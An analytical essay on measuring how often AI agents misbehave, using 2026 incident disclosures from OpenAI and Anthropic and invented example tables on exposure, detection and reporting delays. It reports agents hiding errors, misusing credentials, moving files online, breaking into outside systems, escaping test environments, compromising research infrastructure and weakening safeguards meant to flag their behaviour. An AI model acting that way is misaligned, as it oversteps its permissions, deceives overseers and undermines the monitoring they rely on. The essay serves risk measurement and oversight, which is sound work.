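In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing accounts of serious misbehaviour by their agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure framework at OpenAI. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) says the six September reports involved unreleased AIs in training and evaluation that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these brought the company's total to 19, most of them from May or June.

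Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases that the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5, broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In October, Anthropic also reported unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

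These accounts are evidence that such harms happen, and they help risk analysts work out how they happen. But analysts can't calculate a hazard rate from them, because neither company has published how many runs could have produced an incident.

OpenAI's figures on agent use don't fill the gap. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. But the six September incidents happened in training and evaluation, so dividing them by researchers' agent-hours would combine events from one activity with exposure from another. Customers' use is a third activity. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a human more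 than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. These figures show that exposure is rising fast, but neither is a count of runs or hours.

To calculate a propensity from Anthropic's four break-ins, we should divide them by the number of test runs in which the AI accidentally had internet access. If there were 100 such runs, the propensity would be 4%, and if there were 10,000, it would be 0.04%. Runs in which the sandbox worked should be left out of this calculation, but they do count towards the hazard rate of running such tests.

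The number of incidents can vary by source. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, about four times as many as OpenAI's 19 published cases. The two counts may use different definitions. If an analyst took an older AI's count from a narrow list and a newer AI's from a list whose definition included four times as many incidents, the difference would look like a fourfold rise in harm. If the horizon had also quadrupled, the regression would give a k of 1 when the true value was 0.

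### More use, better detection and late reports

A company can have many more incidents without its AIs becoming more dangerous. In this invented example, an older AI has 10 incidents in a million agent-hours, and the company finds and publishes a fifth of them. The other rows describe possible records for a newer AI with a time horizon four times as long.

| | Agent-hours | True incidents | Share published | Published incidents | Published per million hours |
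|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI | 1 million | 10 | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer AI, ten times the use | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 20 | 2 |
| Same, with better detection | 10 million | 100 | 60% | 60 | 6 |
| Same, and half as dangerous | 10 million | 50 | 60% | 30 | 3 |

In the second row, published incidents rise tenfold while the rate stays the same. A regression on the raw counts would give a k of about 1.7 instead of 0. Dividing the counts by agent-hours corrects this, but not the effect of better detection. In the last row, the true rate halves while the published rate rises by half, so a regression on the published rate gives a k of 0.3 when the true value is -0.5.

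OpenAI changed how it detects incidents during 2026. In July, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then expanded its monitoring and restricted the computing environments used for training. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company began rolling out a new process for staff to report safety problems. The restrictions should make incidents rarer, while the monitoring and reporting should make the company notice more of them, and we can't separate the two effects using the published count.

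An agent can also interfere with detection directly. In an October incident report, OpenAI described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. OpenAI found those cases, but if an agent weakens safeguards without being caught, fewer of its later problematic actions will be recorded. If AIs with longer time horizons are better at this, their recorded rates will be too low.

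Late discovery also makes new AIs look safer. Two of the October incidents, which OpenAI rated critical, had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months. Suppose that incidents occur evenly over time and take an average of four months to come to light, with exponentially distributed delays. The company would know about 68% of the incidents from an AI in use for a year, but only 21% of those from an AI in use for two months. The newer AI would seem about three times safer for this reason alone. An analyst can correct for the delay by recording when each incident happened and when someone found it.

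Companies also choose what to publish and when. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). If the most severe cases come out first, the published record will seem to show severity falling over time. Calculating a rate requires every case that meets the definition, including unremarkable ones, though publishing selected cases may be the right way to warn people quickly.

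### What a usable record would hold

A usable record would list harmful events and agent-hours separately for each version of an AI, since totals for a whole company can hide large shifts between AIs. In August, OpenAI moved work with its Astra-class AIs into more secure environments because of evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to their reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but the total barely changed because work with other AIs grew.

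The record should also group agent-hours by how long the tasks take humans. In the next invented example, each AI has 16 events in 4 million agent-hours, so their overall rates are identical.

| AI | Human time of tasks | Agent-hours | Events | Events per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour horizon | Under 1 hour | 3 million | 6 | 2 |
| 8-hour horizon | Over 4 hours | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
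| 32-hour horizon | Under 1 hour | 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 32-hour horizon | Over 4 hours | 3 million | 15 | 5 |

On tasks of similar length, the newer AI's rate is half the older one's, which gives a k of -0.5. The overall rates don't show this because people give the newer AI longer tasks. The record should also include the number of runs, so that an analyst can calculate rates per run for harms that arise once per task.

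Events need a definition that stays fixed from one AI to the next, such as an agent's use of an account, file or computer outside the permissions set for its task. "Rogue behaviour" is too vague, because staff may apply it more strictly after a scandal. If a company comes to prefer another definition, it can count events under both for a few months, much as METR measured several AIs on both TH1 and TH1.1. The company could also plant staged violations in its logs and see what share the monitors flag, to estimate how many events its monitoring misses.

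Serious events alone would probably be too rare to estimate the slope k precisely. With two AIs whose horizons differ fourfold, an analyst needs about 64 events from each to estimate k to within 0.25, even if the AIs differ in no other way. At 2 events per million agent-hours, that takes 32 million agent-hours per AI. If 1,000 researchers used agents as much as OpenAI's researchers did in October, they would need about 700 working days to accumulate that many hours. Their company would have replaced the AI several times by then.

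Counting blocked attempts could provide enough events. If safeguards stop 100 attempts for every one that gets through, the same researchers would generate the required number in about seven working days. But the slope for blocked attempts might differ from the slope for serious harm, because AIs with longer horizons may be better at getting past the safeguards. Companies could check whether the two slopes match by pooling their counts of serious events under a common definition.
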